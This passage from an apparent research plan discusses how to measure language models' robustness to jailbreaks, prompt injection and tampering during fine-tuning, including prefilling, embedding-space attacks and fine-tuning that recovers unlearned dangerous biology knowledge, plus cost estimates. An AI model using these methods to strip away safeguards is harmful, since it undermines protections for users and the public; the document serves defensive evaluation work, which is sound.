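The experiment should optimise new attacks against each model, with the same number of attempts for each. For attacks that search for a string, such as GCG, this means the same number of iterations, which takes about the same compute on two models of equal size. For passages in ordinary language, it means the same number of candidates. Mamba-2's apparent robustness disappeared under a longer search, so trying 95 candidates on one model and seven on the other could by itself make the first look less robust.

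The researchers should also save every successful attack and replay it on all the other models. This takes little extra compute and shows whether particular attacks still work after fine-tuning. Before the main experiment, they can adjust the attack's strength on spare copies until it succeeds against both starting models between 20% and 80% of the time, which leaves room for the rates to rise or fall.

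Testing models during fine-tuning can reveal differences that tests at the start and end miss. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that becomes unsafe after 50, even if both are equally unsafe at the end. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps to recover dangerous knowledge of biology and tested them every 100 steps. Safety did not fall steadily, and some models temporarily became safer again. Each test used only 100 questions, so small improvements could be noise.

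*TamperTest* combines safety and general ability in one score, here multiplied together at each checkpoint and then averaged over the run:

score at a checkpoint = safety × capability

Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. One version of Llama 3 8B, which had special training to resist tampering, shows why the second number matters. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. Guessing on four-option biology questions would give a safety of 0.75, so this model did far worse than guessing and had probably stopped giving valid answers. It came last of the 11. (Its overall score is 0.145 in the study's table and 0.161 in the text, but either figure puts it last.)

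For Mamba and Pythia, it would be better to report the two measures separately, because their product doesn't show which measure changed. The tests should also include harmless requests, to detect a model that refuses everything. Researchers could use the toolkit from *TamperBench* (2026), which runs harmless and harmful fine-tuning on a model, then applies standard tests of refusals and general ability.

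### Cheaper tests

Running strong attacks at every checkpoint would take too long, but weaker ones might be enough for most checkpoints. Beyer and colleagues tried plain requests, prefilling and an embedding-space attack, all of which need far less compute than their full set of attacks. Prefilling writes the beginning of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. An embedding-space attack changes the numbers that represent each token instead of the token itself, so it requires access to the model's weights. Plain requests and prefilling take about one second per request, and the embedding-space attack takes about five.

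Plain requests ranked models from different families best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the full attacks, against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Beyer and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers and measured it after different numbers of steps, up to 300. Results from all three tests broadly followed those of the full attacks as the defence took effect, and plain requests again gave the best ranking. A team could therefore use these tests to track a model through defensive fine-tuning, and run full attacks at the start and the end.

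Plain requests rank models well only in large numbers, because they rarely succeed against robust models. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding-space attack ranked models better. If the true success rate is 2%, a test with 50 requests will record no successes about 36% of the time. With 300 requests, that happens less than 1% of the time.

These results come from jailbreaks on models with fewer than 10 billion weights. They may not hold for prompt injection, where models trained with Meta-SecAlign looked almost immune to fixed attacks but were vulnerable to adaptive ones. The relationship between results on a weak test and a strong attack could also change during fine-tuning, if training teaches a model to refuse plain requests without making it harder to attack. Running the full attacks on a few models from each treatment would show whether it does.

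Che and colleagues ran a different kind of test, which included attacks that change the model instead of the prompt. They took 65 models trained to forget dangerous biology and tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five attacks used the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model, for example by fine-tuning it briefly, removing some of its weights or altering its internal activity. On 64 of the models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack that the rest of the team couldn't see in advance, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the models.

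A short fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of how much a clever prompt might recover. Other kinds of tampering were better predictors. Removing weights, or briefly fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, recovered more from the models that were also more vulnerable to prompts. When the researchers used four attacks to predict how each model would do against the worst prompt attack, adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

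The same data bear on whether resistance to prompts survives training. Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, lowered Llama's score on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Across the best models from each of the eight methods, the Spearman correlation between scores under prompt attacks and scores under tampering is about −0.16. Resistance to prompts did not predict resistance to tampering here, but eight methods are too few for a firm conclusion. The tampering was also meant to recover the knowledge, unlike most security fine-tuning.

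Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine models and found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and prompt attacks, which they attributed to the small number of models. Tampering results did correlate well with those of a private jailbreak method that works over several messages. Their main result may therefore extend beyond forgotten knowledge, but it needs to be tested on more starting models than one version of Llama.

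The crossed design would benefit from a short tampering test before the treatments begin. Researchers would fine-tune a spare copy of each starting model for 16 steps on encyclopaedia text, attack it, and check whether the change in attack success rate predicts the model's final robustness better than the original rate does. If it does, a red team should spend some of its time on that test instead of on more prompts.

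### What it would cost

With three instruction-tuned copies of each of the two models, made with different seeds, the five treatments produce 30 models to attack. Beyer and colleagues' full set of attacks takes about 48 hours per model for 100 requests on one high-end Nvidia chip, so 30 models would take about 1,440 hours. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, that would cost about $4,300. Using 300 requests would triple the cost. Their timings include models larger than these two, so the actual cost could be lower, but prompt injections and hidden-state attacks would add to it.

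Fine-tuning would take much less. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token. For 2.8 billion weights and 50 million tokens, that is 8.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations, or a little over an hour at 200 trillion calculations a second. The experiment needs six rounds of instruction tuning and 24 treatments, so the 30 runs would take about 35 hours in total. This assumes the defensive data use ready-made injections. Adversarial training that searches for new attacks in every round would take far longer.

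A complete experiment takes so long mainly because it repeats the pre-training. By the same rule, pre-training one new version of Pythia-2.8b would take about 7,000 hours, nearly five times as long as all the attacks on 100 requests. A model with 410 million weights would take about 1,000 hours. The sensible order is to run the five treatments on the two existing models, then use the ten small Pythia models to test whether differences between runs persist after fine-tuning, and pre-train matching small Mamba models only if the first results justify it.

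### Two models and a small budget

The bank needs to know which candidate will be more robust after the bank fine-tunes it, not whether attention or chance made one more robust. The most direct way to find out is to fine-tune each candidate twice on the data the bank plans to use, with a different seed each time, and attack all four models. If two copies of the same candidate differ as much as the two candidates do, the bank has no good reason to choose between them on robustness.

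Testing all four models with plain requests and prefilling would take about 40 minutes for 300 requests. The bank should add injections hidden in the kind of documents it uses. It can then keep one copy of each candidate and run the full set of attacks on 50 requests, which would take about two days.

A small test is more informative if both models get the same requests, because only requests that succeed against one model and fail against the other help show which is more robust. Suppose that out of 300 requests, 20 succeed only against the first model and 8 only against the second. If the models were equally robust, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The bank could reasonably prefer the second model, unless it is noticeably worse at the security work.

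If the bank can fully train only one candidate, it should still train both for a few steps as a trial. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single step of fine-tuning on biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. If a candidate's refusals collapse that quickly, the bank can ignore its starting attack success rate.
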